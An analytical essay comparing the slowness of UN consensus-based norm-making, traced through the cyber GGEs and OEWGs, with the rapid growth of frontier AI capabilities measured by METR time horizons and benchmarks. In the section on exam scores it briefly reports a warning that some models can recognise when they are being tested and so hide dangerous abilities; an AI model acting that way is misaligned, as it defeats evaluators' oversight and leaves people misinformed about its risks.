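# Slow UN consensus and fast-changing frontier AI: whether the mismatch in pace is fatal, and what could be done about it

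## What does it mean to say that the UN is too slow for AI?

The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, is an organisation of 193 member states whose governments negotiate common texts on security, trade, health and technology. It has no parliament that can legislate for its members. Since 1998 they have discussed how states should behave in cyberspace, and in the 2020s they began discussing artificial intelligence (AI).

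People often complain that the world's governments, and the UN with them, move too slowly for AI, and the UN's own staff say so too. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), an article for the UN's news service, starts from the premise that AI is outrunning governments. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Türkiye, told the General Assembly that September that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue". These complaints are about different things. Dickinson meant governments in general, Erdoğan wanted a treaty, and the Panel was worried about safeguards, most of which are designed by companies rather than the UN. Working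 out what "slow" means for the UN requires some knowledge of how it works.

### How the UN makes its texts

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, whose yearly session opens in September. The Assembly divides its agenda between the full meeting, or plenary, and six Main Committees, on which every state also sits. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and it took up cyber questions. The Second Committee handles economic and financial matters and has lately debated AI. A committee discusses an item, then negotiates and approves a draft, and the plenary decides whether to adopt it. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for student conferences, describes the work as a cycle of debate, negotiation, decision, implementation and reporting.

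The UN General Assembly makes decisions by passing *resolutions*. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, these are recommendations, so a state that ignores one breaks no law. Only the Security Council, which has fifteen members, including five permanent members with a veto, can pass resolutions that bind all UN members. The Assembly can, however, use resolutions to arrange the UN's own affairs, including by founding new bodies. According to the United Nations, the Assembly set up the Scientific Panel, a group of 40 experts on AI, on 26 August 2025 and instructed it to report every year.

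Such an instruction is called a *mandate*. It sets a body's subject and the kind of result states expect from it, and often its membership and lifetime. Topics outside the mandate tend to go undiscussed. According to *UN Norms*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the negotiators on cyber security left out crime, which belonged to another UN office, and espionage, which the major cyber powers did not want to discuss.

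Two kinds of temporary body did most of that negotiating. A *Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE) is small, works for a fixed term and meets behind closed doors. According to *Regulating Cyberspace* (Marconi and Greco, 2025), the cyber groups had 15 member states at first and 25 by 2019, always including the five permanent members of the Security Council. An *Open-Ended Working Group* (OEWG) admits every member state. That answers the criticism that GGEs are exclusive, but people interviewed for *Regulating Cyberspace* thought agreement was harder to reach in the larger group. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has since replaced the cyber OEWGs and held its first substantive session in July 2026.

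Both kinds of group write reports, which may contain norms. A *norm* here means an agreed statement of how states should behave that is not legally binding, so a government that accepts one only gives its word. RUSI gives an example that states have not adopted, which is that no state should plant malware in another country's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. A *treaty* is legally binding, but only on states that formally consent to it, usually by ratification, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The same sentence can be first a norm and then a treaty clause, if experts write it into a report, the General Assembly endorses the report by resolution, and states later copy it into a treaty. States continue to disagree about taking that last step on cyber security. Russia and China favour a binding agreement, while the United States and its partners are content with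 existing law and voluntary norms.

### Consensus, unanimity and majority voting

GGEs and OEWGs decide by *consensus*, meaning they adopt a text without a vote if no state objects, so one objection can block it. This is weaker than *unanimity*, which would require every state to say yes. According to the UN's guide, a state that dislikes a paragraph can still let the text through and explain its reservations in a speech. Under *majority voting*, a text passes even if a minority of states objects.

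Whether a single state can block a text depends on the body's rules. In the General Assembly, a state can end consensus by asking for a vote, but the resolution can still pass. In a body whose rules require consensus, one objection stops the text. On 28 March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which governs cross-border sales of weapons, at a conference that could adopt it only by consensus. A few days later, the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, as *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts.

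The Assembly could adopt resolutions by majority vote, yet it adopts roughly 80 per cent of them by consensus. According to the guide, this is because a recommendation takes effect only if governments choose to follow it, and a government that voted against a text is less likely to carry it out. Voting was the usual practice in 1945, when the UN had 51 members.

The Assembly has recently made decisions on AI both by consensus and by vote. It created the Scientific Panel by consensus. Fifteen months later, in November 2026, its Second Committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia proposed the draft, which supported the work of the Panel and of the Global Dialogue, the yearly UN meeting on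 AI governance, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). By voting, the committee avoided a long search for agreement. By the guide's logic, it also produced a weak text, since 104 states voted against it or abstained.

### Frontier AI and the pacing problem

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Both definitions closely follow the usage of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The models that count as frontier change over time, so a rule that names this year's leading models will soon apply to models that are no longer in the lead.

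Well before the current wave of AI, lawyers had noticed the general difficulty, which they call the *pacing problem*, that technology tends to change faster than the rules meant to govern it. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection of essays edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In his chapter, Gary Marchant argued that computing power, DNA sequencing and other technologies were improving exponentially while American legislatures, agencies and courts were taking longer to react than they had in earlier decades. The widening gap left some technologies under obsolete rules and others under none.

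Marchant's example of a law that assumes nothing will change comes from air pollution. The US Congress tied its clean-up requirements to the ozone standard of the day and made no provision for a change in that standard. Yet the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically, and any update would make the old requirements absurd. Congress could have avoided the mistake without foreseeing any new technology, because the statute itself called for the updates.

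Whether law should keep up with technology at all is debatable. Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the volume, considers the proposal that lawmakers should wait to regulate a technology until it nears public use. He replies that lawmakers who start late have more to learn at once, and that the technology may by then be "locked in", so entangled with other systems that it is hard to change. This is a good argument against waiting that long, but it doesn't establish how early lawmakers should start, and a rule written before anyone knows what a technology does may guard against the wrong thing. The Scientific Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to decide well, but if they wait for it they may decide too late. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he presented the Panel's report (UN News, 2026).

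Marchant had national law in view, and mostly the law of one country. Kenneth Abbott, a law professor at Arizona State University, pointed this out in a chapter of the same book, and asked what becomes of the problem between states. Abbott (2011), in *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*, goes through Marchant's slow institutions one at a time and finds that internationally they barely exist:

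- There is no world legislature.
- There is no world regulator with general powers. The World Health Organization can adopt regulations for states, but only in narrow circumstances and usually with a right to opt out.
- There are courts, but a judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to the case.

That leaves treaties and custom, the law that develops from what states habitually do and accept as obligatory. Custom usually develops gradually. Treaty talks are slow and costly, and they have traditionally favoured diplomats over technical experts. Abbott concluded that, in their traditional forms, both are even less suited to fast innovation than national law is. So some of the remedies Marchant lists, including specialised courts and expedited rule-making by agencies, would need substantial changes to work at the UN.

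Abbott also described a cause of delay unrelated to procedure. States compete to host new industries, so each has a reason to regulate its own firms lightly whatever the others do, although all might be better off if all regulated. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rabitz (2025) goes further in *A theory of international technology regulation*, arguing that uncertainty about a new technology and states' unequal capacities together create a collective action problem severe enough to rule out robust cooperation. If Rabitz is right, an international body may be slow because some of its members do not want an agreement, and a better procedure would not speed them up.

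Despite both difficulties, Abbott still supported international action, but in a smaller role. It would coordinate and steer national laws through a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general duties and lets the parties add detail as they learn more. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, 2006) had already proposed one for a single technology. The book chapter *Technology and International Institutions* similarly gives international institutions a limited but indispensable role in managing what crosses borders. On that view, the UN has to be quick enough for the tasks that states cannot do separately, but it need not match the speed of a laboratory or even a national regulator.

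### Four kinds of delay

A UN text can lose time at four points, and people who call the UN slow seldom specify which they mean.

*Agenda delay* is the time between a problem becoming visible and a UN body getting a mandate to deal with it. Its start is hard to date, and some of the delay may be prudent, given the evidence dilemma. It can also last indefinitely. Cyber espionage has been well known for decades, yet RUSI was still urging states to put it on the agenda after the last OEWG closed in 2025.

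*Agreement delay* runs from the mandate to the adopted text. Critics of consensus usually have this one in mind.

*Implementation delay* is the time between a text's adoption and compliance by governments and the firms under their jurisdiction. For a treaty, it includes ratification. For a norm, it can last indefinitely, because ignoring a norm does not in itself break a legal duty. Marconi and Greco found no mechanism in the cyber talks to hold states accountable for harmful conduct.

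*Revision delay* is the time from when a text stops fitting the technology to when states change the text. The UN's voluntary cyber norms date from 2015, and RUSI observes that they do not address cloud computing, big data or AI. The guide's cycle ends with reporting and has no stage for revision. Somebody has to put an old text back on the agenda, so a revision delay usually includes a new agenda delay and a new agreement delay, with less public alarm to shorten them.

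A process can be slow in some of these four ways and fast in others. Suppose AI agents start making false emergency calls to ambulance services in other countries. The calls begin in January, and by March the Assembly has given an OEWG a mandate, because every government runs ambulances. The group then takes four years to agree on a norm that agents must identify themselves when they call, because two delegations dispute who answers for an agent that a foreign company operates. Telephone companies implement the norm in six weeks, since they have had the software ready for years. Later the agents switch from calls to sending false alerts directly to the dispatchers' computers. The norm covers only calls, and states take five years to amend it.

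The agenda and implementation delays here were short, at two months and six weeks, while the agreement delay was four years and the revision delay five. A majority vote might have shortened the agreement delay. Broader wording that covered any contact with an emergency service might have made the amendment unnecessary, but it could also have given the two delegations more to argue about.

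## How long did the UN take to agree on cyber norms, and what did it get?

In October 1998, Russia introduced a draft resolution on information security in the General Assembly's First Committee. Russia wanted governments to say whether it was advisable to develop "international legal regimes" to protect the world's information and telecommunications systems (UN, 1998). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Nearly seventeen years later, experts from twenty states agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and states added no more norms in the next ten years of talks.

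### Eight rounds of talks

For the first few years, the Assembly mostly asked governments for their views. It then set up six GGEs, starting in 2004, and two OEWGs. The table draws mainly on a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), and, for the later rounds, on the UN's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). *Confidence-building measures* are practical steps, such as exchanging contact details, that make one government less likely to misread another's actions.

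| Years | Body | Consensus? | What it added, or why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | First GGE, 15 states | No | US opposition |
| 2009–10 | Second GGE, 15 states | Yes | A plan to discuss norms, confidence-building measures and help for poorer countries |
| 2012–13 | Third GGE, 15 states | Yes | International law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | Fourth GGE, 20 states | Yes | The eleven norms |
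| 2016–17 | Fifth GGE, 25 states | No | Dispute over self-defence and the law of armed conflict |
| 2019–21 | First OEWG, all states | Yes | Backing for the existing norms from a body open to all members, and principles for helping poorer countries |
| 2019–21 | Sixth GGE, 25 states | Yes | Guidance on applying the norms, and a statement that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict |
| 2021–25 | Second OEWG, all states | Yes | A directory of contacts, eight confidence-building measures and the Global Mechanism, but no new norm |

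Six of the eight rounds ended in consensus, although the later ones mostly repeated or elaborated on earlier texts.

The first group failed because the United States opposed a report, according to James Lewis's analysis for RUSI. The experts had also considered whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. That question was very important because a rule against harmful content can give a government grounds for censorship.

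The fifth group broke down over international law. Cuba's expert publicly objected to draft language on self-defence and the law of armed conflict, arguing that it would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Cuba still held that view eight years later, when its delegation warned in the UN's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) against "tacitly consenting to the possibility of armed conflict in cyberspace". The opposing view is that states already fight with cyber weapons, so civilians are safer if the existing rules of war cover those weapons.

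After that failure, Russia proposed an OEWG and the United States proposed a sixth GGE. The Assembly accepted both rival plans in December 2018. According to Marconi and Greco, Russia presented its group as an alternative to "club agreements", while the United States, the EU and others did not want the OEWG to become the only venue. The two groups discussed much the same questions in parallel for two years, and both reached consensus in 2021. The OEWG did so partly by moving unresolved matters into a summary by its chair, which states did not have to approve.

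### Where the years went

The UN took sixteen years and eight months to get from Russia's draft to the norms, or about eleven years counting from the first GGE. The second OEWG closed in July 2025, just over ten years after the UN agreed on the norms, without adding a new one.

Very little of that time was spent negotiating. The experts who wrote the eleven norms met for four five-day sessions between July 2014 and June 2015. Each of the three earlier groups also held four sessions. If those sessions were as long, the four groups together met for about sixteen weeks in eleven years.

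States planned some of the gaps between groups themselves. After the first group failed in 2005, the General Assembly passed a resolution at its next session asking for a second group to start in 2009, as the second group's chair recalled in his report to the UN (2010). Governments could have avoided that four-year wait by asking for an earlier start, but not by holding longer or better-run meetings.

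The twenty days are also a misleading measure of how fast the UN can work, because the experts built on two earlier reports. The 2010 report had put norms on the agenda, and the 2013 report had settled, at least on paper, that international law applies. A group that had to reach all three agreements in eleven months might have ended without agreement, as the first group did.

### What the eleven norms ask of states

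The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) runs to 17 pages, of which the norms take up little more than one. The norms fall into five groups:

- Three ask for restraint. A state should not knowingly let its territory be a base for wrongful acts, damage critical infrastructure, or attack another state's computer emergency teams.
- Four are about cooperation. States should work together on stability in general, exchange information and help prosecute terrorists and criminals, answer requests for help when another state's infrastructure is under attack, and encourage people to report software vulnerabilities.
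- Two are about precautions at home. States should protect their own critical infrastructure and take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for technology products secure.
- One is about judgement. After an incident, states should consider all the relevant information, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible.
- One is about rights. States should respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression.

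The norms on restraint matter most for security, and they are carefully worded. Under the infrastructure norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use to serve the public. But this covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful can also consider itself compliant. The experts did not define critical infrastructure, and in 2025 states confirmed that each of them decides for itself what counts. Malware that lies dormant in a power grid has not yet damaged or impaired anything, so a state could plant it and argue that it had complied with the norm. The peacetime ban proposed in Lewis's analysis would close that gap.

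The norm on territory is also narrower than it looks. Under it, states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts". A government that avoids finding out what happens on servers in its territory can deny that it knew. In law, an "internationally wrongful act" is a state's breach of its international obligations, so on a strict reading the norm does not cover a criminal gang that works only for itself.

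The norm on emergency teams has no such legal qualification. These teams contain attacks and restore the affected systems. Under the norm, a state should not harm the information systems of another state's teams or use its own teams to attack anyone. The two halves depend on each other, since a government would have little reason to spare a team it suspected of attacking it.

In December 2015, the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to be guided by the report. Reactions outside the UN were mostly positive. Just Security's *International Law and the UN GGE Report on Information Security* treated the report as an important step towards global norms, and Politico called it a "breakthrough". In *The 2015 GGE Report*, Grigsby was less enthusiastic and pointed out that much of the report's language came from earlier ones.

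Lewis, who had served the group as a consultant, calls the eleven norms the "high-water mark" of UN cyber negotiations, mainly because states in the later rounds did not want to go beyond ideas the GGEs had already discussed. Delegations to the OEWG proposed two new norms, one on access to information technology and one on countermeasures, but the OEWG adopted neither. A commission funded by the Netherlands suggested others, which Lewis considers marginal or redundant.

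His account of how the experts agreed also makes the achievement look smaller. They avoided discussing espionage and treated offensive operations only in general terms. Russia and China would not accept the law of armed conflict by name, so the experts listed four of its principles (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) in a separate section on international law, without saying where they came from. Each side could then say that it had not given way, and the dispute returned in the next group.

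### The last bargain, July 2025

The second OEWG had a mandate to develop the norms further, change them or write new ones. By its last session, from 7 to 11 July 2025, it had agreed on three annual progress reports but no new norm. Its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, put forward four versions of the final report. The third was 28 pages, down from 45, according to Digital Watch, which follows digital diplomacy.

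Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the drafts and describes a dispute over a checklist of practical actions for applying each of the eleven norms. Britain and Ireland praised the checklist, while Russia and Iran said that states had not discussed it enough to adopt it. The United States, the Netherlands and Canada wanted to delete passages about developing new norms, which Russia and Iran wanted to keep. The final report mentions possible new norms but leaves them out of its recommendations, and it sends the checklist to the Global Mechanism for more discussion. Allison Pytlak, writing in RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, describes the loss of the checklist as part of a compromise over new norms. The loss may not have mattered much, since Lewis says the checklist set a low standard, with items such as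 acknowledging receipt of a message.

States had more trouble agreeing on international law. Under the first draft, a cyber operation would count as a use of force if its scale and effects were comparable to those of a conventional use of force. The EU, Britain, Australia and South Korea supported this test, but Russia, Cuba and Iran had it removed. Gafoor also took out a reference to a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war, which a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference had adopted by consensus in 2024. Australia regretted that the paragraph on states' legal discussions did not mention human rights law.

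Some critics overstate these cuts. The report's section on law opens by reaffirming that international law, and the Charter in particular, is "applicable and essential to maintaining peace", although Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) and the Stimson Center, an American think tank, both claim that the chair removed earlier language reaffirming that international law applies. The report also records that states exchanged views on humanitarian law, which Switzerland welcomed. But after almost five years of discussion, states failed to agree on how the law applies in particular cases.

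Gafoor had also proposed a permanent thematic group on international law within the Global Mechanism. The African and Arab groups, Brazil and Thailand were among its supporters, but several of the governments most committed to applying existing law helped to remove it. The United States opposed the group because some states had said they would use it to promote a new binding treaty. Egypt, which called the removal "very alarming", replied that the group could only make draft recommendations, which would still need consensus. The EU and Australia preferred to discuss law together with other topics, and China had other objections.

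States dropped or scaled back other proposals. The United States raised the planting of malware in infrastructure, but states reached no consensus on mentioning it. Developing countries wanted a UN fund to help them improve their security, but states put it off for further discussion. States noted that large language models had made malicious cyber activity easier, but they recommended continued discussion of threats.

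States kept the eleven norms, the eight confidence-building measures, the contacts directory and the possibility of new binding obligations, "if appropriate". They also settled the remaining details of the Global Mechanism. They had agreed by 11 a.m. on the last day, unusually early for this group. Global Partners Digital suspects that the text was the lowest common denominator. That is a fair description of the sections on norms and law, but less so of the agreement on a single permanent body, since states had argued about its form for years and could easily have ended up with two rival bodies again.

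### Did the norms change what states do?

The most concrete product of the talks is the Points of Contact directory, a list of officials whom other governments can reach in a serious cyber incident. The experts recommended one in June 2015, and the UN launched it on 9 May 2024, almost nine years later. The UN secretariat sends the contacts a test message every six months, and Gafoor organised simulation exercises in March 2025. Bean reports in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* that the tests succeeded, and counts the directory among the group's main gains. Russia cites it as proof that consensus works. But some states had still not named a contact in July 2025, and a reply to a test message does not show that the directory can calm a crisis. In Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG’s legacy*, the researcher Jenne-Louise Roellinger writes that the directory's next phase depends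 on whether states use it.

The talks also led governments to publish their interpretations of how international law applies in cyberspace. More than 35 states have done so, according to the Stimson Center. Nemanja Malisevic of Microsoft told Digital Watch that encouraging these statements was the OEWG's most substantive contribution, but that the group had produced few tangible outcomes that improve security. France and Czechia have cited the norms when publicly blaming another state for a cyber attack. Some countries have also begun applying norms at home, particularly the norms on infrastructure and supply chains.

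All of this is evidence that governments talk differently and, in some cases, defend themselves better, but not that they attack each other less. In February 2025, the United States told the OEWG that China was planting malware in infrastructure around the world. China's delegate asked whether the United States could promise that it had never done the same. That July, Microsoft reported that hackers, including some linked to the Chinese state, had exploited a flaw in its SharePoint software. They broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

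Joe Devanny, who teaches war studies at King's College London, draws the harshest conclusion. In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, Devanny (2025) calls the norms self-evident at best. At worst, states break them so routinely that the norms undermine confidence in the whole process. He concentrates on the three norms of restraint. Cybercrime has grown since states agreed not to tolerate wrongful acts from their territory, and he thinks malware planted in infrastructure was a worse problem in 2025 than in 2015. He also repeats security researcher Dave Aitel's observation that governments disagree internally, so a diplomat can accept a norm in New York while an intelligence agency at home carries on as before.

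Devanny's trend doesn't prove that the norms had no effect. Governments hide these operations, and nobody knows how many they would have carried out without the norms. Attacks could have increased for other reasons, such as the spread of hacking tools, but less than they otherwise would have. The same uncertainty makes it hard to credit the norms with any effect. Good evidence of restraint would be a case in which a government called off or limited an operation because of the norms, and neither Bean nor the RUSI collection offers one.

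Defenders of the UN process mostly point to the commitments it has built up and preserved. Louise Marie Hurel, in the same RUSI collection, argues that each UN text cites the last, until there is a record of what all states have accepted and a common language for complaints. Eugene Tan, a researcher in Singapore, told Digital Watch that a large majority of states had resisted every attempt to roll back earlier commitments. That resistance held through Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the 2025 report reaffirms all eleven norms.

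The agreed wording has held up better than agreement on what it means. Russia joined the consensus that international law applies in cyberspace in 2013 and again in July 2025. But its statement on the 2025 report called the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing law unacceptable. The two positions are compatible only if "applies" means very little. A shared text still helps a state complain about another's conduct, because the accused government has accepted the standard, but it does not settle whether the conduct breached that standard.

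Lewis accepts much of the criticism, including the lack of accountability, but still wants the Global Mechanism to address offensive operations and espionage, even if agreement takes years. Devanny expects more from smaller groups of states and from putting pressure on offenders. He rates only one UN product highly, *capacity building*, which means training and other help for countries with weak cyber defences. He worries about that too, because the United States and Britain are cutting their assistance.

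Devanny and Hurel disagree mainly about whether a public accusation harms the accused. If it does, an agreed standard may deter some attacks by making accusations more credible. Devanny thinks the harm has been small, and points out that Russia's global reputation has suffered little from harbouring cyber criminals. On the evidence so far, he is right about the worst offenders, though smaller states that depend on their neighbours' goodwill may have more to lose.

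## How much does frontier AI change during one round of UN talks?

ChatGPT did not exist when the second OEWG began work in 2021. By the time it closed in July 2025, the group's members had noted that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were making malicious cyber activity easier. The best-known unit for measuring how much AI changed in between, or might change during the next round of talks, comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

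### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because scores on ordinary AI tests are a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, and a computer can check the results.

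METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures task length. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

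Each agent then attempts every task six times. Agents tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times people who have no background knowledge of the project, so an employee who knew it well might need less time.

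Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the start of 2026, had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (The Information, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about seventeenfold from GPT-5's in fifteen months, although METR changed its tasks during that time.

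The doubling time has shortened too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts it at four to seven months for certain software tasks. In the Panel's chart of METR's data, horizons doubled every 6.6 months at first and have doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. Faisal gives about 3.6 months for the November update, slightly below the Panel's range.

### The doubling calculation

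A quantity that doubles every *d* months doubles L/d times in *L* months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). The table applies this formula to three lengths of diplomatic cycle, using the two ends of the Panel's range.

| Length of the talks | Growth if *d* is 7 months | Growth if *d* is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, about as long as the fourth GGE met | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 48 months, about as long as the second OEWG | 116 times | 4,096 times |
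| 60 months | 380 times | 32,768 times |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. The growth factor for the second OEWG doesn't need a forecast because the group has finished its work. Of the 48 months before it closed, 39 came before October 2024 and nine came after. At the Panel's two measured rates, that gives just under eight doublings, or growth of about 230 times. This is near the low end of the table's range because most of the group's work came before the acceleration.

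Equal proportional increases in time horizon can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Working back from GPT-5's horizon suggests that about half of the doublings during the second OEWG fell in the easy range. Doublings since then have been larger steps in ability.

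### Why the long rows of the table are not forecasts

Suppose today's horizon is 40 hours and a new group starts four years of talks. By the end, the horizon would be a little over two working years if it doubled every seven months, or about eighty working years if it doubled every four months. The second figure has no clear meaning, because nobody can time a person on an eighty-year task.

The measure was already becoming unreliable at much shorter task lengths. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. According to Cotra, the twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would take to complete them.

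The effect of a small error in the doubling time also grows with the length of the talks. If *d* is 3.6 months instead of four, the one-year factor rises from 8 to 10, but the four-year factor rises from 4,096 to more than 10,000.

The rate of change can rise or fall. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, she thought this forecast was much too low, and the working week that Faisal reports is close to her upper figure. Some forecasters expect further acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI now helps with the research. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

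Progress could also slow down. METR sees no slowdown yet, but growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages. METR also notes that small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where the curve would flatten. The data therefore can't rule out a slowdown during the next four years or show when one would begin.

The past doubling time is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, tested what happens if the human timings are wrong. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time and has not been tested. For planning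 talks, the doubling time matters more than the horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, even a 2.3-fold error in it shifts the date at which a model reaches a given length by only about five months.

The one-year row is therefore a reasonable basis for planning. The longer rows are good evidence only that negotiators should not expect the models available at the last session to resemble those available at the first.

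### Exam scores

Test scores are a second way to measure progress. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models. According to the Panel, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

These scores may not be directly comparable. Anthropic's model had tools, which in such tests usually means web search and the ability to run code, while the Panel doesn't mention tools when it gives its figures. Part of the 29-point rise could come from the tools. The November score shows that a current system can answer about three quarters of the questions, but not that progress sped up after the Panel's report.

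The best models now score close to the maximum on two other tests in the Panel's report. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Researchers call a test *saturated* when the best models score almost perfectly, so that it can no longer be used to distinguish a very good model from a better one. A test that was hard when a four-year group first met could be saturated before the group finished.

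Saturation hides progress, but test scores can also exaggerate it if models have memorised answers from their training data. The Panel also warns that some models can recognise when they are being tested, which would allow them to hide dangerous abilities.

Epoch AI, a research group, tries to get around saturation by combining roughly 40 tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, the best models gained 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and 15.3 points a year after that. METR's data also show an acceleration, which makes it less likely that the result comes from one organisation's choice of tasks. But Epoch AI cautions that both measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models on such problems by rewarding correct answers, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

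### From tests to real work

METR's November update includes some of that harder work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

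Agents also perform unevenly on real research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI found agents could complete 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on the training of new models, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

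In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from such data that the famous charts are misleading. Naam compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from Google.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, AI would improve at real work as fast as it does on benchmarks, but with a lag. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the lag would be about 20 months at a doubling every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure for real work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If he is right, the table overstates how quickly AI becomes useful in ordinary offices.

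Naam's evidence is too limited to replace METR's trend, though. It covers a few months and two companies, and Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch index instead of measuring them. Some of the tasks that employees give agents may be impossible for anyone, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to apply METR's doubling time to all work. Even if horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow 16-fold over a four-year round.

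### Capability and use

People may not use a model for everything it can do. The Panel distinguishes *adoption*, when an organisation builds AI into its work, from *diffusion*, when AI spreads across firms, sectors and countries. Both depend on skills, data and reorganisation. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

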